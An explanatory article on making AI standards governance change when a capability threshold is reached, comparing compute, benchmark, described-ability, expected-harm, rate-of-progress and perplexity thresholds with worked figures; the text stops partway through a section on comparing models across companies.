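# Making the governance of technical standards change when a capability threshold is reached

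## What it means to tie standards governance to a threshold

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements or methods for repeated use, such as the distance between two rails or the steps a laboratory follows to test a machine. The organisations that publish standards have their own rules about who drafts them, who votes on them, who checks that a product complies and whether compliance is mandatory. These rules mostly stay the same as the technology changes. When they do change, it is usually on a set date or because someone with the authority decides it is time.

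A less common arrangement ties the change to what the technology can do. Rule-makers choose a level of ability, called a capability threshold, and agree beforehand to change how the standard is written, checked or enforced once the technology reaches it. The idea has become pressing in artificial intelligence, where new abilities arrive within months but a standard takes years. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models, each proposed making developers' next steps depend on how far the technology has advanced.

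### What a standard is, and who writes it

The usual definition of a standard comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013) reproduces it, defining a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results". These must be for common and repeated use, and aim to achieve the best possible order in a given context.

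*Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous, and the committee's leadership judges whether it exists. The draft then goes to a formal vote, and passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it.

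The definition leaves open whether anyone has to comply. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* uses "standard" for voluntary documents and "technical regulation" for mandatory ones, but an explanatory note states that standards as defined by ISO/IEC may be either. This wider definition is more useful for thinking about thresholds, because a document can go from voluntary to mandatory without any change to its text.

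Several kinds of organisation write standards for AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes ISO and IEC as private institutions in which national delegations have equal votes. The International Telecommunication Union is part of the United Nations system, so its work is more political. The IEEE is an engineers' association with its own standards arm, where most participants are from the United States. Industry consortia and government AI safety institutes publish test suites, guidance and technical reports. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and found that documents from these newer groups often work like formal standards in practice.

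Standards governance means the rules that determine who writes a standard, how members adopt and revise it, who checks compliance, and whether compliance is voluntary or required. Each of these can change on its own. For example, a government could move drafting to a public institute if it worried about large technology companies' influence at ISO and IEC. Each country has one vote there, but some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that these companies place experts on several national committees and so influence more than one country's position. The voting rule can change too, and ISO and IEC already use more than one. A full International Standard needs a two-thirds majority, while a Publicly Available Specification, a quicker document for urgent market needs, requires only a simple majority.

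The US International Trade Administration's guide *WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* lists testing by a laboratory, certification by a certification body and the supplier's own declaration as ways to show that a product conforms to a standard. If an outside laboratory's test replaces the supplier's declaration, the company selling the product no longer judges whether it conforms. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees noted that language models change constantly, so a certificate may lose its value soon after a body issues it. Legislators can make compliance compulsory by referring to a standard in a law, a practice that Roberts and Ziosi call widespread. Revision can also speed up or pass to other people. For example, ISO and IEC let a committee propose a separate maintenance agency for a document that will need frequent modification.

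### Two kinds of threshold

Crossing a *governance threshold* changes the rules themselves, or the people who make and enforce them, while crossing a *duty threshold* changes what a developer must do under the existing rules.

Most AI thresholds are duty thresholds. They appear mainly in safety frameworks, the written policies in which AI developers say how they will manage severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, says in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that every such framework sets levels at which a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. Outlook India, in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a set of additional safeguards that Anthropic must introduce as its models reach specified levels. When a model crosses one of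 these levels, Anthropic takes on more duties, but nobody else gains the right to write the policy.

In most of the November 2026 proposals, crossing a threshold would change only what developers do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", as Mint's *Explained* quotes him. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit to stopping at those limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on his essay. Both ideas would need new rules to start with, and Amodei's would need a new law, but a later crossing would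 not change those rules.

Crossing a governance threshold might instead replace self-declaration with outside certification, or move the right to revise a standard from an industry group to a ministry. The line between the two kinds of threshold is not perfectly sharp. A lawyer could redraft any governance threshold as a fixed rule with a condition inside it ("once X happens, the ministry writes the standard"), and on paper nothing would then change at the crossing. In practice, a threshold is a duty threshold if crossing it doesn't change who writes the standard, who checks compliance or what legal force the standard has.

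The distinction also affects who has a stake in the result. Under a duty threshold, a developer is normally responsible for its own model. A governance threshold tends to affect all developers at once, so when one company's model crosses it, competitors also come under new rules. Companies far below the threshold therefore have a reason to dispute a finding that it has been crossed, and the company closest to it has a reason to test its model less rigorously.

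### The six parts of a threshold clause

A threshold clause is the written rule that changes how a standard is governed when a model reaches a set level of capability. A complete clause names a quantity, a way of measuring it, the value that serves as the threshold, who decides whether a model has reached that value, the consequence, and a procedure for revision.

Here is an invented example. Suppose an industry consortium publishes a voluntary standard for testing whether AI models can break into computer networks. The test consists of 200 simulated networks, and a model's score is the share of them that it breaches. The consortium and the government agree on this clause:

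> The threshold is reached when the National Testing Institute confirms that a model, with its safeguards off, has breached at least 60 per cent of the 200 test networks with one attempt at each. Ninety days later, every developer selling models in the country must comply with the standard, and the Institute replaces the consortium as the body that may revise it. From the start, only the Institute may change the test or the 60 per cent figure. It reviews both every year and must allow 60 days for public comment before changing either.

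Without a quantity to measure, the clause would apply when models become "dangerous at hacking", and two honest experts could disagree for years about whether that had happened. With a quantity but no value, everybody can watch the scores rise, but nobody knows which score triggers the clause. OpenAI's proposal was in roughly this state when it appeared. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

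How a capability is measured can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of breaching any given network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt at each network, it breaches about 60 of the 200, half of the 120 that the clause requires. With three attempts at each, its chance of breaching a given network rises to $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66 per cent, so it breaches about 131 and crosses the threshold. Both results would be correct under a clause that did not fix the number of attempts.

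If nobody has the authority to decide which measurement counts, the developer can report 58 per cent, the Institute can get 63, and the consortium will go on treating its standard as voluntary. OpenAI's proposal has this gap too. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify what the monitoring milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

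Under Anthropic's plans, the decider is Anthropic itself, which has a stake in the outcome. The company postponed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment work (the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend). Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic alone decides when that work counts as ready, and that no outsider can check the dates. Amodei's legislative principles include independent audits of developers' risk reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports that idea but asks who would do the audits and who would decide whether a report is good enough.

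If a clause names no consequence, reaching the threshold leads only to an announcement. A vague consequence is not much better. If the example said only that "the standard becomes mandatory", it would be unclear whether the duty fell on all developers or only on the one whose model crossed the threshold, and whether it covered models already on sale. The consortium might also keep the right to edit a standard that its own members now had to obey.

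The example shows why drafters should include a procedure for revising the test, though it is the part they could most easily leave for later. If the 200 networks leak into the data on which developers train their models, a model may score well more from memory than from skill, and without such a procedure it would still trigger the clause. The opposite problem, a test that is made too hard, is probably worse. Until the crossing, the consortium owns the standard, including the test. If it could also change the test, it could keep its power indefinitely by making the test harder whenever a model came close, so the example gives the Institute control of the test from the start. The example leaves unclear whether the standard would become voluntary again if the Institute later raised the figure to 80 per cent and no model reached it.

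### Why anyone would want such a clause

Tying standards governance to a threshold is attractive mainly because rules made early may fit the wrong technology, as has already happened with AI. Roberts and Ziosi found that committees had largely developed the existing standards on bias with classifiers in mind, which sort cases into groups, such as job applicants to interview or reject. An auditor can check a classifier by counting how many people it selects from each group. A large language model produces text, and such a count captures only a little of what could be unfair about it, so it is doubtful how far the older standards apply. A note to the ISO/IEC definition advises that standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience", which are scarce at the front edge of a new field.

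Rules started late may not be ready in time, because standards committees work slowly. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. The practitioners' site ISO27001security reports that under the updated procedures, a project faces cancellation if it isn't finished within 36 months, or 48 with an extension. In September 2026, Amodei forecast that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful AI agents with the wrong aims could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He runs a company with a stake in how the rules turn out, and he may be wrong. But if he is even roughly right, a committee that began work on the day he published would finish too late. Amodei thinks legislation has the same problem ("passing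 laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly"), and he wants companies to set standards together voluntarily while legislators work.

With a threshold clause, people debate and draft the new arrangement in advance, and it takes effect when the technology reaches the threshold. This only helps if the standard is already written by then. If the invented clause had required the consortium to *begin* writing a standard once a model scored 60 per cent, the country could have waited another two or three years for it.

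A fixed date is simpler than a capability threshold because everyone can plan around it and nobody has to measure anything. ISO and IEC, for example, give every standard a "stability date" by which the committee must have reviewed the text. The date is at most five years away for a first edition and at most twelve years away after each confirmation. But whoever picks a fixed date is guessing how fast the technology will move, and a bad guess brings the change years too soon or too late.

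Deciding case by case avoids the guess. An ISO or IEC committee may also open a revision whenever it considers a change necessary, and it can then weigh evidence that nobody foresaw. The drawback is that people argue about whether to act when they have the most to lose from the answer, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that without predefined thresholds decisions about safety measures "may become more ad hoc". A threshold clause still relies partly on both the calendar and case-by-case judgment. In the invented example, the trigger is a test score, but the review happens every year, and the Institute still has to decide whether to confirm a particular model's result.

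## Which quantity the threshold is set on

The invented clause on hacking sets its threshold on how many of 200 simulated networks a model breaches. Its drafters could instead have used the computing power that went into training the model, a description in words of what a dangerous model can do, or an estimate of how much damage attackers would cause with the model's help. They could also have measured how fast models are improving instead of the level they have reached.

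Any quantity legislators chose for the threshold would be a proxy for harm, which they mostly care about but nobody can measure before it happens. The quantities people can know early are poor guides to harm, and the better ones come late or need a lot of guesswork.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds on compute, capability and risk. The table below adds rates of progress and splits capability thresholds into test scores and written descriptions, because the two lead to different disputes.

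| Quantity | Example of a threshold | When people can know it | Who can check it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $10^{25}$ operations | Roughly before training, exactly at the end | The developer, or the company that rents out the chips | Better methods, and anything that happens after training |
| Benchmark score | 60 per cent of test networks breached | After training, or on unfinished versions during it | Anyone with the test and access to the model | Abilities outside the test |
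| Described ability | "Can automate attacks on well-defended targets" | After testing, once somebody has interpreted the results | Mostly the developer | A shared meaning for the words |
| Expected harm | One billion dollars of extra damage a year | After testing, once the developer has a release plan | Auditors who can inspect safeguards and crime data | Any kind of harm that nobody has modelled |
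| Rate of progress | Five times the usual rate for three months | After a new model has a score to compare with an older one | Anyone with the scores and the dates | How dangerous the model is |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can calculate it before training starts. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second will perform about $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 90 days. The company that rents out the chips can do the same calculation without seeing the model. No other candidate for the threshold is available this early, so a rule that must apply before training begins can hardly use anything else.

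Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny and some precautions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk.

The main problem is that a model can gain a lot of ability after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points to inference, when the finished model is run. A model can do better by attempting a problem several times or reasoning for longer before answering. The hypothetical hacking model crossed the threshold only when it had three attempts at each network, but its training compute stayed the same. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only $10^{24}$ in one that uses more compute at inference.

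Those figures are illustrative, but the effect has been observed in tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which AI agents attacked a simulated corporate network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it act in a loop, also adds ability that a count of training operations doesn't measure.

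In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability, though its training run may fall far below the threshold. A rule could add the large model's compute to the small one's, but somebody would then have to trace where the outputs came from, which is hard if the developer collected them from a competitor's product. Ansari adds that compressed models can run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can keep records. Fine-tuning an existing model, or reusing parts of one, can also keep the new training run small.

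Training methods improve too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that pace, a model that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP to train today would take about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ in two years, so increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed limit. If developers also kept buying more chips, more models would exceed the limit, including some no longer near the frontier. Regulators can keep adjusting the limit for better algorithms, but no limit on training compute would account for what users do with a model after training.

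### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Perplexity, the measure in OpenAI's proposal, is a similar kind of score, although it doesn't measure success at a task. Benchmark scores are more relevant than compute because they measure what the model does. Anyone with the test and access to the model can repeat the measurement.

A test that stays useful is hard to find. Anterola and colleagues want one on which current models still score well below the maximum, which independent researchers have confirmed, and which bears directly on the risk. They reject Cybench, a popular set of hacking exercises, because the best models already score about 93 per cent. They prefer the simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps.

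One proposal would require developers to strengthen their safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of an attack at least some of the time, with a budget of 100 million tokens. No model released before 2026 had managed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in 2 of 10 trials, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Setting the threshold at any success rate above zero means nobody has to defend a particular figure such as 5 per cent. The rule still has to specify the token budget, since a model that fails every time with 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

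A benchmark threshold is probably the easiest kind to verify, but it covers only the abilities the benchmark tests. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that success on the simulated network isn't a direct estimate of success in real crime. The test would also miss a model that is useless at long attacks but excellent at writing fraudulent emails.

### Abilities described in words

AI companies mostly write their thresholds as descriptions. A description can cover abilities that no test measures, and it does not go out of date when models master a benchmark. But someone, usually the company that built the model, has to decide whether the test results match the description.

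Anterola and colleagues set out the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic side by side. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Company, document and level | What the model must be able to do | What the threshold depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025), High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Ability |
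| OpenAI, same document, Critical | With tools but no human help, find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
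| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | – |

The same model could reach OpenAI's High level but not Google DeepMind's threshold. For example, a model might find and exploit flaws in office routers without human help. If the flaws are useful to attackers, that is enough for High. But if criminals can already buy working exploits for those routers cheaply, the model adds little to the harm they would do anyway, so it does not meet Google DeepMind's threshold.

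A model could also add a great deal of harm without automating anything, for example by making human hackers five times as productive even though they are still needed at every step. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, makes this objection to the High level. The objection assumes that High requires automation. The word "including" in OpenAI's text arguably allows other ways of removing a bottleneck to count, so OpenAI could defend either answer on whether such a model reaches High.

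Two models from April 2026 show the practical effect. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it also meets OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. An earlier version had described the worrying abilities but put off setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Any precautions Anthropic took over the model's hacking ability were therefore not triggered by a cyber threshold in its policy.

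Comparisons like this go out of date quickly. The entry for Google DeepMind was already one version behind when the paper came out in July 2026, because the company had published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new "Tracked Capability Levels" but criticises the company for still relying on internal judgment.

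OpenAI's entry has stayed current longer. The company was still applying the same High and Critical levels in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for cyber offence, so understanding even one company's position requires reading more than one document. The paper takes Anthropic's cyber entry from version 3.0 but quotes version 3.2, from April 2026, on biology and automated research.

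A description can also turn out to mean something its writers didn't intend. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons applies to models that "significantly help" capable groups to make weapons far worse than past catastrophes. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it conceded that "many models already" give such groups significant help if the words are taken literally. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading missed the risk it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. That may well be the right judgment about the model, but an outsider with only the published text could not have predicted it.

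AI companies rarely put numbers on their risk thresholds or safeguard targets. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 per cent. Eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for putting numbers on the thresholds for their risk indicators. They tended to use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to get round a model's refusals.

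The researchers graded the companies' documents, not their conduct, and they read a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Their marks for individual companies are therefore less useful now than the overall pattern. xAI's framework suggests why a company might prefer to describe its thresholds in words. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Whatever xAI's reasons were, keeping the numbers would have made it obvious that its model Grok 4 performs above them on cyber tests.

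### Expected harm

If legislators care about harm, they could try to set the threshold on it directly. Koessler and colleagues call this a risk threshold, meaning a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, legislators might require that a model raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a given number of percentage points.

Other industries already set limits on risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

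A limit on risk is more principled than a list of abilities, because people must state how much risk they will accept before they know which model is at stake. But estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a company that must stay below a limit has an incentive to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the limit indirectly. Somebody decides how much risk is acceptable, researchers work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and developers then mainly test for those abilities. Koessler and colleagues also argue that regulators should help decide how much risk is acceptable, because regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide what risk the public should bear.

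Companies have barely begun on that first step. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed expresses its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

Anterola and colleagues try to carry out the calculation. They divide cybercrime into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and for each pathway they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the total with the model minus the total without it. They then adjust for the release condition, meaning who can get access to the model. In their worked figures, they count only the extra attempts that the model makes possible, so the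 sum is

$$H_r = \sum_j s_{r,j} \times N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

where $N_j$ is the number of extra attempts on pathway $j$, $P_j$ their chance of success and $h_j$ the harm per success. The factor $s_{r,j}$ is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public service. It is higher if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which let anyone run and alter it) and lower if access is restricted.

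Two of their ten pathways show how the estimate works. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume that criminals make 50,000 attempts a year and that a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 5,000. If 60 per cent of the added attempts succeed and each success costs 4 million dollars, the extra harm is 12 billion dollars a year. For business email fraud, they assume that the model adds 300,000 attempts a year and that 20 per cent succeed at 250,000 dollars each, which adds 15 billion dollars. The extra harm from both pathways is 27 billion dollars a year if the public has access to the model.

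Publishing the weights doubles the harm to 54 billion dollars. If the developer serves only vetted customers, the factors are 0.009 for ransomware and 0.005 for email fraud, and the harm falls to 183 million dollars (108 million from ransomware and 75 million from email fraud). The same model can therefore be on either side of a billion-dollar limit depending on who may use it, a difference that neither compute nor a benchmark score can reflect.

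The total across all ten pathways is 67.9 billion dollars for public access and about 320 million dollars for vetted customers. Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a reference level of one billion dollars a year. They take that figure from California's frontier AI law, SB-53, although the law applies it to a single incident rather than to a year's crime.

The totals are weakly supported because the paper chooses most of its inputs itself and presents them as illustrations. All the totals depend on an estimate that cybercrime costs 500 billion dollars a year, which has a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 billion to one trillion. The paper gives no source for the access factors. It also leaves out the benefit of AI that helps defenders, although cutting the harm from phishing, fraud and other common attacks by 75 per cent would still leave 30.7 billion dollars. The conclusion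 that public access exceeds the reference level holds across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime, but the figure for vetted customers depends heavily on factors that nobody has measured.

A more awkward problem with using the total as a trigger is that it barely depends on the ability that Anterola and colleagues test. The estimate is 49.9 billion dollars for a model that never completes the simulated attack, 55.9 billion for GPT-5.5 and 67.9 billion for Mythos Preview, because most of the harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crime. A limit of one billion would therefore have applied to publicly available models well before any of them could complete the attack, and it would not distinguish the models that can. Anterola and colleagues instead propose setting the threshold at the first complete attack on the simulated network, which they argue would stand even if the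 harm estimates changed.

### Why the method gives no figure for biology

The same formula applies in principle to biological weapons, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, but researchers lack the data to fill it in. For cyberattacks, they can correct a bad estimate using breach reports, surveys of victims and databases of known flaws. The number of successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero. Experts can estimate each number in the formula, such as how often an attack would succeed from beginning to end and how many casualties it would cause, but they have no past attacks to check their estimates against.

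Current tests also can't measure progress at every stage of an attack. Anterola and colleagues identify six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. Models already score close to the maximum on written questions about planning, so those questions can no longer measure improvement. On a virology test relevant to enhancing the agent, the best models score about 52 per cent, against 22 per cent for human experts. Researchers have no agreed test for preparation and delivery, which depend much more on laboratory skill and equipment.

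Anthropic's own trials come closest to covering the whole chain. They compare the protocols that people produce with and without a model's help. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without a model. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the closeness to 2 and the later drop may both be noise. Outsiders cannot repeat the trials.

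Even a reliable ratio could mislead. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of producing a sound plan, from 40 to 80 per cent, while the chance of getting through all the later stages stays at one in 100,000. The overall chance of success also doubles, from 4 to 8 in a million, so a threshold of "twice as likely" would be met even though success remains extremely unlikely. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a future threshold to count only the help that a model gives with acquiring, preparing and delivering the agent, where attackers now get stuck. Nobody has published good estimates for those stages, so their proposal specifies what a threshold should measure but gives no number that a regulator could use today.

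### Rate of progress

For some clauses, the speed at which capability improves matters more than its current level. If crossing the threshold requires a committee to review its standard every six months instead of every five years, the drafters need to know how quickly the standard is going out of date. Speed also matters for AI that helps to build better AI, because faster progress makes most other risks harder to manage and no single kind of attack or accident accounts for the danger.

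All three companies have a threshold of this kind. OpenAI's applies when a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the usual rate of progress that is plausibly due to automated research. Google DeepMind's requires progress to be "substantially accelerating" and gives no number.

Anterola and colleagues reconcile the two numerical versions by counting the progress above trend. A year at double speed gives an extra year of progress. Three months at five times the usual speed gives four extra quarters, the same amount. They propose the second version as a minimum for every company. Under it, a model crosses the threshold if progress has run at five times the baseline rate or more over at least three months.

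The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. It stays useful as long as some of those benchmarks are still hard. The rate of progress is the difference between two models' scores divided by the time between their releases, and the baseline comes from a fixed past period. If the baseline moved forward with each new model, steady acceleration would raise it too and might never show up as a break in the trend.

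The paper applies this to Mythos Preview, using scores that Anthropic calculated with its own selection of benchmarks. For the baseline, it takes the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 161. Its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, had scored 152 just 61 days earlier, so the rate is

$$\frac{161 - 152}{61} \times 365 \approx 54 \text{ points a year}$$

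or 3.3 times the baseline. But 61 days is less than three months, so the rule requires a comparison with the model before that, Opus 4.5. The rate is then 2.7 times the baseline.

| Comparison model | Its score | Days before Mythos Preview | Points a year | Multiple of baseline | Score needed to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 | 175 |

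Mythos Preview falls short on both comparisons, so the choice between them did not affect the verdict. But a score of 170 would have crossed the threshold against Opus 4.6 and missed it against Opus 4.5. If a clause specified only "five times the baseline rate", each side could pick the comparison that suited it.

A company can also change the result by delaying a release. If Anthropic had released the same model 61 days later, Opus 4.6 would have been old enough to serve as the comparison. The rate would then have been 9 points in 122 days, or 1.6 times the baseline. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, and they suggest outside audits because companies don't always publish that date.

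The shared rule is also weaker than Anthropic's own threshold for some patterns of growth. The two match when progress runs at exactly five times the baseline for three months. At Mythos Preview's pace of 2.7 times the baseline, Anthropic's models would gain an extra year's worth of progress in a little over seven months, which would satisfy the numerical part of Anthropic's threshold. But progress could continue at that pace for years without meeting the shared rule, because it would never reach five times the baseline.

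Neither calculation identifies the cause of the acceleration. A company might have bought more chips, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds both concern progress caused by AI. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether spending on compute jumped at the same time, though they argue that unusually fast progress may justify extra precautions whatever its source. The measurement also comes late, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model existed. The model's own contribution to research will show up only in its successors' scores.

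## Perplexity as a shared measure of AI progress

The Epoch index can score a model only after its developer has finished it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants the industry to track perplexity, which developers can measure while a model is still in training. He argued for this in "Perplexity and Intelligence", a post OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 with a graph of its own results since GPT-3.5. AI companies typically treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

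Pachocki expects models with surprising new abilities soon. He asks other developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack the safety cases for them (the arguments that a system is safe), by the time anyone first uses them. He also asks developers to adopt an industry standard that sets the first in a series of limits on development and states what people must achieve before anyone goes past it.

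On 30 November OpenAI published a statement in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. These limits could change as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman also proposed that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and consider it, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds.

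The comparison with IQ is a bit misleading, because IQ measures a person relative to other people and perplexity has no human reference point. Developers could use perplexity to help decide when to demand more safeguards, but not to measure how much smarter than people a model is.

### What perplexity measures

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a very large collection of text, one token at a time. The result is a base model, which developers then train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Perplexity measures how well the base model predicts text that its developers kept out of training.

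At each position in the test text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next, takes its logarithm, and averages over the whole text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, and the perplexity is $e^L$. If a model always gives equal probability to four tokens, one of which is right, its perplexity is 4. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

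OpenAI reports log-perplexities but doesn't state the base of the logarithm. The table treats these as natural logarithms, which are standard in machine learning. The third column converts each loss $L$ into $e^{-L}$, the typical probability the model gives the right token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
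| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, which OpenAI does not name | 0.76 | 47% | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Expected next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

With base-2 logarithms, the perplexities would be lower (1.99 for GPT-3.5 and 1.69 for the mathematics model), but their order would be the same. Both are low with either base because the test text is OpenAI's internal codebase, and code is full of repeated patterns.

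Pachocki describes pretraining as training a "compressor", because prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. A compression program can use a model's predictions to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes, so better predictions produce a smaller file. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla this way to shrink text to 8.3 per cent of its original size, as VentureBeat's *LLMs are surprisingly great at compressing images and audio, DeepMind researchers find* reported. The ordinary compression program gzip shrank it to 32.3 per cent.

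However, a model with a lower loss can get fewer answers right. Suppose two models face ten questions with two possible answers each. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so its top choice is always correct and its loss is 0.51. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on nine questions and 0.05 on the tenth, so it gets one question wrong, but its loss is only 0.35. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this trade-off in general and finds that perplexity favours a more confident model only if its accuracy has also risen enough. This is probably a minor problem for Pachocki, because he uses perplexity to follow large changes between generations of models, not to choose between two similar ones.

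### Comparing models from different companies

A shared limit requires scores that can be compared across companies, which rules out per-token losses because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

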